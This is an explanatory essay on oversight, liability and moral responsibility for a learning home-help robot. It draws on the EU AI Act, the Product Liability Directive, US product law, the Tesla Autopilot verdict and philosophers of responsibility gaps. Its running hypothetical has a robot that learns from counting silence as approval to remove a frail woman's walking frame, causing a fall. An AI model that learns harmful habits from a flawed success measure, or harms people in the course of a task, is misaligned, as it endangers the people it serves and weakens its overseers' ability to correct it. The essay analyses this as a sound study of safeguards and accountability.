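Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limitations, detect anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system so that it comes to "a halt in a safe state". A switch that only cuts the power to a balancing humanoid would not meet this last requirement. The system must also help overseers remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

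The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These include human oversight but not Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A robot's maker might therefore have to provide good controls, while these rules would not require anyone to train the carer who uses them.

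The Machinery Regulation's clause on self-evolving machines requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct the machine to maintain its inherent safety. The clause does not specify who must be able to do this or how quickly. A monthly release from the factory hardly makes correction possible at all times, and a stop button halts the robot without correcting it. The clearest way to comply would be to provide a local control that pauses learning and a stored version that a technician can restore without waiting for a new release. Even if the carer had had both, she might not have used them, because the clause does not require anything to alert her that correction is needed.

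### Meaningful human control

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for *meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Tracking* requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Neither condition requires anyone to watch the robot constantly.

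In the bedroom, the relevant reason is that the woman needs the frame to walk. A robot that tracked this reason would leave her frame beside the bed but might put away a spare that nobody used. Version 40 would take both, so it does not track the reason. The original version would leave both, which is much safer, but it does not track the reason either, because it would leave the frame even if nobody needed it.

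Tracing also fails, or nearly fails. The carer knew what the frame was for, but did not know that the robot treated her silence as approval. The engineers understood the learning procedure but not the household. The person who wrote the maker's rule 7, which approved the last update automatically, comes closest to knowing enough, but only if he saw that many small changes could add up to a dangerous one. Combining these people's knowledge does not help, because tracing requires one person who understands enough.

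Nyholm questions whether people should always want complete control over robots. He argues that the more a robot resembles a human being, the more wanting to control it fully resembles wanting to control a person, which is at least symbolically troubling. But he accepts that control over pure tools is generally good. A robot that puts slippers away is close to a tool, so a humanlike face would not be a good reason to leave out the stop button.

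An approval gate could send the carer a photograph, which would go some way towards meeting both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. If she answered no, knowing that her answer decided what the robot would do, the robot would respond to her reason for keeping the frame beside the bed. She would need to know that the robot also learned from evenings when she said nothing, but she would not need to understand neural networks. The conditions do not specify exactly how much more she would have to understand.

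## Who pays when learned behaviour causes harm

Suppose the woman broke her hip when she reached for the missing frame, and the operation, the nursing and the alterations to her house cost €80,000. She might claim the money from the robot's maker, the company that supplied its perception network, the agency that employs her carer, or her son, who bought the robot. If none of them has to pay, she or the public health service bears the loss. Legal liability is separate from moral blame, because the law can make a company pay for harm even if nobody did anything wrong.

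### Fault, defect and insurance

Under *fault liability*, which English-speaking lawyers call negligence, the woman must prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. The law does not treat a robot as careless, so she has to find a careless decision by a person or a company. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula. It is careless to omit a precaution if

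B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose 1,000 of the maker's robots live with people who use walking aids, each robot has a 1 in 500 chance per year of causing a fall by removing one, and a fall costs €100,000. The expected loss is €200,000 a year. If a test that checks every update for this mistake costs €20,000 a year, it is careless to leave it out.

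The formula can be applied only if somebody could have estimated P. Courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not every step that led to it. The maker can truthfully say that nobody foresaw a robot classing a walking frame with the laundry baskets, but it is easy to foresee that a tidying robot might put something out of reach of a frail person who needs it. The experiments by Shao and colleagues, in which software agents learned harmful habits from good ratings, make it even harder for a maker to argue that such harm was unforeseeable.

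Under *strict product liability*, the woman does not have to prove carelessness, only that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her. Courts traditionally looked for the defect in the product as it left the factory, but the robot that took the frame away was running version 40, which it had learned after it left. If the "design" is the original version, it was sound, because it left walking frames alone. Version 40 was plainly dangerous, but nobody at the company had designed it. The woman's best argument is that the design is the learning procedure together with its measure of success. Both were in the robot when it was delivered, and both were flawed because they counted silence as approval. She can show this without interpreting the network's weights.

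*Liability insurance* covers compensation that a person or company has to pay. It works well when claims are frequent enough to predict and do not all arrive at once. If 10,000 robots cause four injuries a year at €150,000 each, the insurer must charge €60 per robot each year plus its costs. If the injuries are independent, more than nine will occur in fewer than one year in a hundred. If the only danger is instead a faulty software update to the whole fleet, with a 1 per cent chance each year of injuring 400 people, the average is still four injuries a year and the basic premium is still €60, but the insurer must be able to pay €60 million at once. Robots that learn separately avoid this danger, though those with the same learning rule may well draw the same wrong lesson in similar homes. Past claims for these robots are also less useful for predicting next year's, because the robots keep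 changing.

### Defects under the revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union adopted common rules on product liability in 1985, when products were normally finished objects. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces those rules and keeps liability strict. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

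The Directive defines software as a product. A company that sells a perception network to a robot maker is therefore a component manufacturer and can itself be liable. The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. If the maker had built an open-source network of this kind into the robot, the woman could still claim from the maker, but not from the volunteers who wrote the network.

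Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the specific needs of the intended users, and the product's "ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after it goes on sale. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

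This test concerns the safety of the product, not the mechanism inside it. Buyers of a learning robot may have to expect that it will sometimes put a slipper in the wrong cupboard. But if the maker sold it as a help for frail people, they can surely expect it not to take away a walking frame in the night. The woman may be able to establish the defect just by showing that the robot took the frame, even if nobody can explain what happened to the robot's representation of it. The maker could try to lower expectations by warning in the manual that the robot is unsuitable for people who use walking aids. The product's presentation is one of the circumstances considered under the test, so the warning would count, but it would count for little if the advertisements showed the robot helping someone with a walking aid.

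### Defects that arise after the sale

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This is the obvious defence for the manufacturer of a robot that first treated the frame as clutter in version 26. But the European Parliament and Council removed this defence for defects caused by software, missing safety updates or a substantial modification, provided that these are within the manufacturer's control.

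The EU Product Liability Directive's definition of control has two parts. The first covers manufacturers who supply or modify components themselves or authorise others to do so, and the second covers any manufacturer able to supply software updates. The text does not join the two parts with "and" or "or", but the law firm Matheson treats the ability to supply updates as sufficient in *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). On that reading, a maker whose robots download monthly releases remains in control of them. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) concludes that manufacturers may be liable for defects that arise from continuous learning while the AI is under their control.

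The maker would have a weak argument if it objected that the robot produced version 40 alone and nobody supplied it, because the exclusion covers software in general and mentions updates only as an example. A maker could more plausibly claim to have lost control if it had shut down its update service years earlier. It could then use the defence for behaviour the robot learned after the shutdown, but the woman could still argue that the learning procedure was defective when the robot was sold. She would probably be right, though no court has ruled on the point.

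Another defence protects a manufacturer if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone, not just that manufacturer, to discover the defect. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after the sale, knowledge that becomes available during that time also counts. The defence should fail here because a simple simulated test would have revealed the mistake. It might succeed for a learned behaviour that no known test could have exposed. According to Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, nine countries had chosen to keep the defence, some with exceptions for particular sectors, while Finland's draft law left it out.

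Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. They cannot claim more than ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The ten-year period starts again when a substantially modified product goes on the market or into service. The directive's recitals apply this to modifications that result from continuous learning, so the law may treat a robot that has changed enough as a new product. But what counts as substantial depends on the product-safety rules, and the Machinery Regulation excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. A manufacturer with a broad enough update plan could therefore argue that an eleven-year-old robot had never been substantially modified, whatever it had learned.

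### Proving the defect and its effect

The woman doesn't have the logs, the stored versions or an engineer. Under Article 9, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would be useful for a change log full of module numbers and scores.

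Article 10 then provides several presumptions, all of which the maker may rebut. The court presumes that the product was defective if

- the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence,
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to prevent this kind of damage, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

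The rule on obvious malfunctions suits a robot that drops a pan of soup better than one that tidies a bedroom exactly as it was trained to. For harder cases, Article 10 also requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that they are likely. A robot with forty versions of a neural network seems close to a standard example of such complexity. Eversheds Sutherland points out that Finland and Sweden have dropped "excessive" from their proposals. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that this may conflict with the Directive, which generally forbids member states from setting a different level of protection.

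### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states have to transpose the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. At least five had passed laws by early December. Reed Smith lists laws passed in Hungary in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. In November, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia, overlooking the Lithuanian act. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Latvia's parliament, the Saeima, passed a new liability law two days later, according to its announcement *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu*. That law also covers AI systems and takes effect on 9 December.

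Other countries are likely to be late. In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Ireland's government promised to be on time, but Matheson found no published draft five days before the deadline. In August, Reed Smith found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. An injured person generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company, so in a late country she may have to use the old rules. National courts must interpret those rules in line with the new ones as far as they can.

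The new rules apply to products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording said after 9 December, but the old 1985 directive covered only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a robot first sold on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap. A robot sold in 2025 normally remains under the 1985 rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) argues that a substantial modification or update after the starting date may bring an older product under the new rules. The new directive's articles support this better for substantial modifications than for ordinary updates. If learning counts as a substantial modification, a robot bought under the old rules could move to the new ones, and someone would need to know when that happened.

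### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive helps the woman claim against manufacturers and certain other businesses in the supply chain, such as importers, but it does not help her prove that the care agency was careless. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims of that kind. It would not have made anyone strictly liable, but it would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did.

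The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), an article on the news site The Next Web, describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for liability rules to return. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act mainly regulates what companies do before and after they sell a system, and does not give an injured person a general right to compensation. Claims against careless users of robots therefore depend on the fault laws of the 27 member states.

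### Design, manufacture and warnings in American law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, but courts generally distinguish three kinds of defect. A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does. This definition fits the robot badly because, although version 40 differs from what the maker delivered, the maker intended every robot to change. The woman would have a better case if the maker's specification required its robots to leave walking aids alone.

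Under one widely used test, a product has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The woman could propose a design that capped total drift, or one that sent the carer a photograph for approval. Her lawyers would need expert witnesses to show that these designs were practical. Courts in some states, including Florida, instead ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, which is closer to the European test.

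The third kind of defect is a *failure to warn*. The maker never told the household that the robot treated an evening without objections as a success. If the carer had known this, she might have objected in the first week instead of just bringing the frame back. A warning that "the robot learns from experience" would have been true, but she would not have known from it what to do.

American courts normally examine the product as it was when sold, and no federal statute resembles the European exclusion for software within the maker's control. The woman should therefore base her claim on the learning procedure rather than on what it produced in the sixth week. Many states also require a seller to warn customers about a danger it discovers after the sale, if a reasonable seller would. A maker that collected nightly data and saw frames disappearing in other houses could be liable for failing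 to warn, even if the original design was acceptable.

Courts have not settled whether software sold by itself is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI, a chatbot app, to proceed, and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. The question hardly affects the maker of a complete robot, but it could decide a claim against a company that licensed a neural network to the maker over the internet.

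### The Miami verdict on Tesla's Autopilot

The best-known recent American verdict on automated machinery arose from a car crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the vehicle, and the crash killed her and badly injured him.

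The judge dismissed the manufacturing defect claim before the trial but let the jury consider design and warnings. In August 2025, the jury in Miami found McGee two thirds responsible and Tesla one third. It set compensation at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

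The Autopilot verdict shows that a user's obvious mistake need not free the manufacturer from liability. A robot maker that blamed the carer for not reporting the wandering frame could also be held liable. But Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, and the car had not changed its own software, so the verdict does not settle whether a maker is liable for what a machine learns after the sale. A jury's verdict also does not bind other courts.

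The outcome of the case also depended partly on records. Tesla had said it did not have certain data from the crash, but an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer, as The Washington Post reported. An expert could recover much less from a robot that had overwritten its old versions.

No published court decision appears to have dealt with harm from behaviour that a product learned by itself after its sale, so lawyers on both sides have to argue from cases about products whose behaviour does not change, animals and careless employees.

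### The maker, the supplier, the agency and the son

These results are likely for the walking-frame accident if the European country has written the Directive into its national law and the robot went on sale after 8 December 2026.

| Defendant | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the robot | Probably liable for the whole loss | Liable if she proves a defective design or an inadequate warning |
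| Supplier of the perception network | Liable only if the network itself was defective | Much the same |
| Care agency | Liable only if careless, under national law | Liable only if careless |
| Son, as owner | Liable only if careless | Liable only if careless |

If the maker is outside the EU, as many makers of home robots are, the woman can also claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, she can claim from the business that warehoused and dispatched the robot.

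The supplier will argue that its network left walking frames alone when it was delivered, and that the maker's learning procedure changed this behaviour. Under the European Parliament and Council's rules, a component manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect is due to the design of the finished product. If the supplied network stayed frozen and all learning took place in an add-on module, the supplier can easily prove this with a hash showing that the network is unchanged. If the robot rewrote the network itself, the supplier would need stored versions for its defence, and the maker holds those.

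The agency's liability depends on what the carer knew. She brought the frame back many times, and a careful agency might have told its staff to report a robot that repeatedly moves a client's walking aid. But she did not know that her silence was teaching the robot. The son has an even stronger defence, unless he ignored a recall or switched off a safeguard. Neither the agency nor the son becomes a manufacturer by letting the robot learn in the house. An agency could become one if it substantially changed robots by retraining them without the maker's authorisation and then rented them out.

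How much each party pays also depends on the rule for sharing losses. Suppose a court finds the maker 80 per cent responsible and the agency 20 per cent. In the EU, the agency's contribution does not reduce the maker's liability to the woman, so she can collect all €80,000 from the maker, which can then seek a contribution from the agency. In Florida and many other states, the maker would normally pay only €64,000, and she would have to recover the remaining €16,000 from the agency. If she was partly at fault, perhaps for ignoring advice to turn on the light, her compensation may be reduced under both systems. A clause in the purchase contract cannot take away her rights under the Directive.

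### When the change log is missing

Suppose an event log proves that the robot took the frame into the hall, but there is no change log to show why. The maker suggests that somebody in the family must have taught the robot to put it there. A complete change log would refute this by showing that the robot learned the behaviour from evenings when nobody instructed it. Without that log, who pays depends on why it is missing.

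| Change log | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Kept and disclosed | Shows how the robot learned the lesson, and weakens the maker's defences | Supports the claim of a defective design |
| Kept, but the maker withholds it | The court presumes a defect | The court can order disclosure and punish a refusal |
| Deleted after the claim | No clear rule in the Directive if it no longer exists | If the deletion was deliberate, the jury may assume the log was unfavourable |
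| Never kept | She must show that a defect is likely, with a presumption if the proof is too difficult | Usually no penalty, and she must prove the defect by other means |

Disclosure under the Directive covers evidence that the maker has, so a company that kept no change log has arguably met its duty without producing one. The German law goes slightly further. According to A&O Shearman, a court may order a defendant to create documents by compiling existing information, and may order third parties such as software suppliers to disclose what they hold. Neither power can recover nightly versions that the robot has overwritten. If the maker broke a mandatory duty to keep records, the woman could try to use the presumption for breaches of safety requirements, but that presumption applies only to requirements intended to prevent the damage she suffered. The recording duties in the Machinery Regulation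 serve inspections by the authorities, so the maker has a good argument that the presumption does not apply.

A missing change log probably hurts the maker more in the EU and the injured woman more in the United States. In the EU, she can rely on the difficulty of proving her case, while the maker must prove its defences. Without the log, it can hardly show that the family taught the robot or that nobody could have discovered the problem. In the United States, she must usually prove that the robot was defective when it was sold. Judges there sometimes let a jury infer a defect from an accident that would not ordinarily happen without one, but that inference is harder if the maker can point to the family's instructions as another explanation. If the maker pays her and then tries to recover part of the money from the supplier, the missing log will weaken that claim too.

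### Paying without a defect

All these claims take time, and an 85-year-old woman may die before a lawsuit about neural networks ends. Under several proposals, she would receive money sooner because her compensation would depend less on why the robot behaved as it did.

One is *strict liability for operators*, under which whoever runs a dangerous system pays for the harm it does, roughly as the keeper of a vehicle does in many countries. In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed this for high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and a €2 million limit for death or injury. The proposal counted as operators both those who use a system and those who keep supplying its data and background support. The Commission did not adopt it. Strict liability would help the woman because she would need to prove only that the robot injured her. The objection is that a care agency cannot inspect or change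 the learning procedure, so making it pay does little to improve that procedure. Placing liability on the company that runs the updates would meet much of this objection.

Compulsory insurance ensures that whoever is liable can pay. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. A similar rule for home robots would leave the insurer, which has experts and time, to argue over who was responsible for what the robot had learned, instead of the injured person. Insurers could also demand logs of software changes or charge more for robots without them. The British Act lets insurers limit their liability if the owner altered the software in breach of the policy or failed to install safety-critical updates.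 Lawmakers would have to adapt that exception for a robot that alters its own software every night.

A *compensation fund* can pay when there is no solvent company to sue. Since the 1980s, an American fund financed by a tax on each dose has compensated people injured by certain vaccines. New Zealand's public accident scheme covers most personal injuries whatever the cause, and in return generally bars lawsuits for compensation. Under such a scheme, the woman would not have to prove anything about the robot. But unless the fund charges makers according to the harm their robots do, a careful maker pays as much as a careless one, and nobody may bother to find out why the frame moved. The Directive lets countries use existing funds or set up new ones for victims who cannot recover from anyone, preferably without public money. When the German parliament passed its new law, it also made a non-binding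 request that the government examine a privately financed fund and compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers.

The most controversial proposal was to make the robot itself liable. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider insurance, a compensation fund, and a legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The idea has a precedent in companies, which are legal persons even though they have no body or feelings. Supporters saw it as a way to compensate victims when nobody could trace a robot's decision to a human.

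In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics objected to the European Parliament's proposal to give some robots legal personality. They argued that it overrated what robots could do and would let manufacturers avoid responsibility. A robot has only the money somebody gives it, and it is simpler to require that person to buy insurance. A manufacturer could also give each robot only €5,000, so someone with an €80,000 loss could not recover the rest from the robot. The Commission never proposed the new status, and Parliament reversed its position in an October 2020 resolution, which stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

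## Whether anyone can be blamed

A court can order the robot's maker to pay €80,000 without finding that anybody there did anything wrong. The woman may still want to know whether someone is to blame for her broken hip. Matthias coined the term *responsibility gap* for cases in which, he argues, nobody deserves blame.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias argues that the operating manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the maker to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results as long as the machine behaves as specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. The same applies to a candle, though its manual is unwritten. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. This division of responsibility doesn't work for a machine that learns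 in use, because nobody can write a manual for behaviour it has yet to learn.

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. Neither the makers nor the operators of a learning machine have enough knowledge of, or control over, some of its actions.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for the harm those actions cause.

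Matthias supports the second premise with a version of his Mars vehicle that learns. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses and an estimate of how difficult the crossing was, and uses these to judge similar ground later. If it drives into a hole, the operator can point out that she didn't command it to. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle decided using facts it had gathered on Mars. The maker of the lift that strands an executive has a similar excuse, since the lift had adjusted itself to the building's traffic. When the robot dog injures a child, Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents who switched it on, or nobody is responsible.

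He doubts that society will give up such machines, so he expects the gap to widen. He also mostly treats moral and legal responsibility as one subject, which makes his conclusion look broader than it is. Strict liability, for example, does not depend on the kind of control he has in mind.

In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. If such a weapon committed a war crime, he saw no fair way to blame the programmers, who may have warned that it was unpredictable, or the officer, who does not control its choice of targets. He also thought it made no sense to punish the weapon, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be unethical, since a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths.

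### The decision to release the robot

A person can be responsible for an event she could not control when it happened. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control at that moment, but he knew he might have a seizure and chose to drive. The chapter applies the same reasoning to an officer who sends a child soldier into battle and to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. To be responsible, they need to foresee only the kind of accident that happens, not the particular accident.

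The chapter concludes that responsibility does not require control over the course of events. More accurately, the necessary control can come earlier, in the decision to start something risky. Either version undermines Matthias's argument, because releasing a learning robot is such a decision. He partly concedes this in a footnote, accepting that a maker might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers. But he treats this as a separate point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell.

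That reply may work for sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey tower, but it is weak for the home-help robot, whose maker could have frozen the learning, capped the total drift or tested every update with a walking frame beside the bed. People at the company chose to count an evening without objections as a success, and they could have foreseen this kind of harm. If they gave it no thought, they deserve some blame, even though they could not have predicted how version 40 would behave.

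The handbook chapter is less convincing about who would be to blame. It names the user as the most obvious candidate among everyone involved, from funding to use, because users have a duty to consider what might go wrong. A military commander has advisers and training for this, but the woman's son had a manual and a sales brochure, and he couldn't have learned from either that the robot treated silence as approval.

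### Harm that remains after everyone has taken care

Now suppose the driver has had no seizures for ten years, takes his medicine, and has his doctor's permission to drive. If he has a seizure anyway, few people would blame him. Similarly, the robot's maker might limit the drift, test for walking aids, ask the carer about unfamiliar objects, and simulate the hours after tidying, and the robot might still injure someone in a way nobody had reason to expect. The handbook chapter accepts that there may be a responsibility gap when the consequences are unforeseeable, and this part of Matthias's argument still holds.

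The responsibility gap that Matthias describes probably covers fewer cases than he thought. A maker that accepts a known failure rate for a large fleet can expect some robots to fail every night, though it cannot predict in which houses. Contrary to Matthias's view, such statistics partly answer the question of responsibility. The maker knowingly accepted those failures, so people can ask whether it should have done so, and blame the maker if it should not have.

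Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller consider the remaining gap tolerable. Society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for learning machines if makers reduce the failure rate as far as is technically feasible and keep the risk low, both for each person affected and in total. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but object that Simpson and Müller come close to assuming what they have to prove. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but it is disputed whether it can have an equally clear meaning for AI.

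Makers are hard to blame at present because the standard of care is unsettled. Nobody has established, for instance, whether a careful maker must limit the total drift in a robot's representations or only the change each night. Until somebody does, almost any maker can claim to have met the expected standard. Engineers and regulators can remove this uncertainty by writing such standards, and people can reasonably criticise them if they put it off for years.

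### Critics of the responsibility gap

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides replies to the supposed responsibility gap into those that doubt it exists, those that accept it but see little cause for concern, and those that consider it a serious problem. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard (2020) argues against the "prevailing assumption" that technology creates such a gap. He regards responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies. On this view, a community that had never blamed anyone for a robot's learned behaviour could work out how to do so, as it once did for companies. That prediction is plausible, but it does not show that the resulting blame would be fair to the people who received it.

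A different reply sets weaker conditions for responsibility. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), considers a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would be callous of him to dismiss it as bad luck. The parents may ask him to explain what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and failed. Under what Kiener calls *strict moral answerability*, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, whether or not they were at fault.

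When an autonomous vehicle kills someone, many people may meet these conditions, including software engineers, testers, compliance staff, interface designers and users. Kiener therefore argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. The narrower version of Matthias's conclusion can still hold, because people who are answerable can escape blame by showing that they took proper care. A dozen people could owe the woman an explanation even if she could fairly blame none of them. Each might also refer her to the next. The maker could prevent this by naming one person to answer her and giving that person access to the logs.

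Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace much of the disagreement about responsibility gaps to an older dispute about what responsibility is. Some philosophers hold that anger at a person is fair because she is responsible. Others hold that to be responsible is to be a suitable target for anger, gratitude and similar attitudes. Philosophers can therefore agree on every fact about the robot and still disagree about the gap.

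Some critics doubt that a responsibility gap would do much harm. The handbook chapter argues that blame serves partly to prevent the harm from happening again and partly to affirm the victim's worth. A programmer can prevent a recurrence by repairing the system, and a community can honour a dead soldier with a funeral, without blaming anyone. Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that such gaps are sometimes welcome because some moral choices involve a serious wrong or loss whichever option is taken. If two residents of a care home fall at once and the only carer on duty must choose whom to help first, she may blame herself for years whichever she chooses, and having a machine make the choice would spare her that.

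There was no such dilemma in the bedroom, because the robot could have left the frame alone and nobody would have been worse off. A repair prevents the next accident only if somebody has the job of making that repair. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can regularly avoid blame have less incentive to prevent harm. Liability provides some of that incentive, but it falls mainly on the company and may hardly affect the engineer who chose the measure of success.

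### Four gaps and what narrows them

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias dealt with only one of at least four problems. Their definitions of the four follow, applied here to the home-help robot.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly be blamed | The engineers did not know the household, and the carer did not know the learning rule | Standards of care and assigned duties |
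| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | Nobody can tell the woman why her frame was in the hall | Change logs, audits and a person who must explain them |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to a public body | A town supplied the robot, but the maker will not disclose how it learns | Contracts that require disclosure, outside audits |
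| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to fulfil them | Nobody has to consider which objects a frail person relies on | Assigned duties, training and enough time |

Machine learning is not the only cause of gaps in culpability. Large organisations had them long before AI, and secrecy can make even an understandable program impossible to explain to outsiders. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's research on American states that used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits. Some contractors could not or would not explain the software's mistakes.

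Logs and audits help most with moral accountability. With a change log and an audit to interpret it, the maker can tell the woman that the robot learned from forty evenings on which nobody objected, instead of only apologising for a robot it does not understand.

Records help less with culpability, and how much they help depends on why nobody has been blamed. The handbook chapter compares a responsibility gap with two similar situations. If you step in chewing gum on the pavement, somebody is to blame but you can't find out who. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, several people were to blame, but it was hard to establish each person's share. Logs of who approved what can solve both problems. But if everybody took reasonable care, a complete log will show that nobody was at fault, which makes the culpability gap plainer.

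Assigning duties in advance can prevent a culpability gap. If no engineer at the company has to check how far the robots' representations have drifted in total, each can honestly say that it was not her job. If the company gives one engineer that task and requires a weekly report, she can be blamed for a missed warning if she skips the check for six weeks. More importantly, she will probably do the check, and the harm will be avoided.

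Assigning people a duty does not ensure that they fulfil it, however. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish people who don't recognise an obligation, such as an executive who sincerely believes that side effects are not her concern, from those who recognise it but lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The second group includes soldiers who know the laws of war but have too little training with a new weapon, or too little practice in resisting pressure from superiors. This is one reason the two philosophers distrust purely technical or legal solutions and favour designing whole organisations for meaningful human control.

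### Could the robot be responsible?

Some of the difficulty would disappear if the robot itself could be responsible. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, list what an agent must be aware of, or able to call to mind easily, to be responsible for a wrong action: what it is doing, that this is wrong, the relevant consequences, and at least one permissible alternative. The home-help robot fails this test because it represented the frame as clutter, and nothing in its software represented the harm of taking it away. A human visitor who innocently made the same mistake would also have an excuse.

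A more advanced robot might have the abilities that responsibility requires. Roboticists tend to answer any list of missing abilities by promising to build them into the next model, so Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), assume a robot that has them all, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on values. They argue that the robot might still not be responsible, because of how it acquired these abilities.

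Hakli and Mäkelä rely on a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann, a philosopher, happily works twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth prefers a more varied life, for good reasons, until their dean secretly has brainwashers replace her values with Ann's. The two are then alike in every relevant mental respect, but Mele considers only Ann autonomous, because Beth's values came from manipulation. Hakli and Mäkelä think a programmed robot resembles Beth. In their view, its makers gave it goals it cannot get rid of, and this undermines its responsibility for the actions that stem from those goals.

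Hakli and Mäkelä say that this argument still applies to a robot that learns, because without some built-in objective, such as a reward to maximise, it would have no motive to do anything, including learn. The home-help robot fits their description. It rewrote its own representation of a walking frame, but it did so to meet a measure of success that it had not chosen and could not change.

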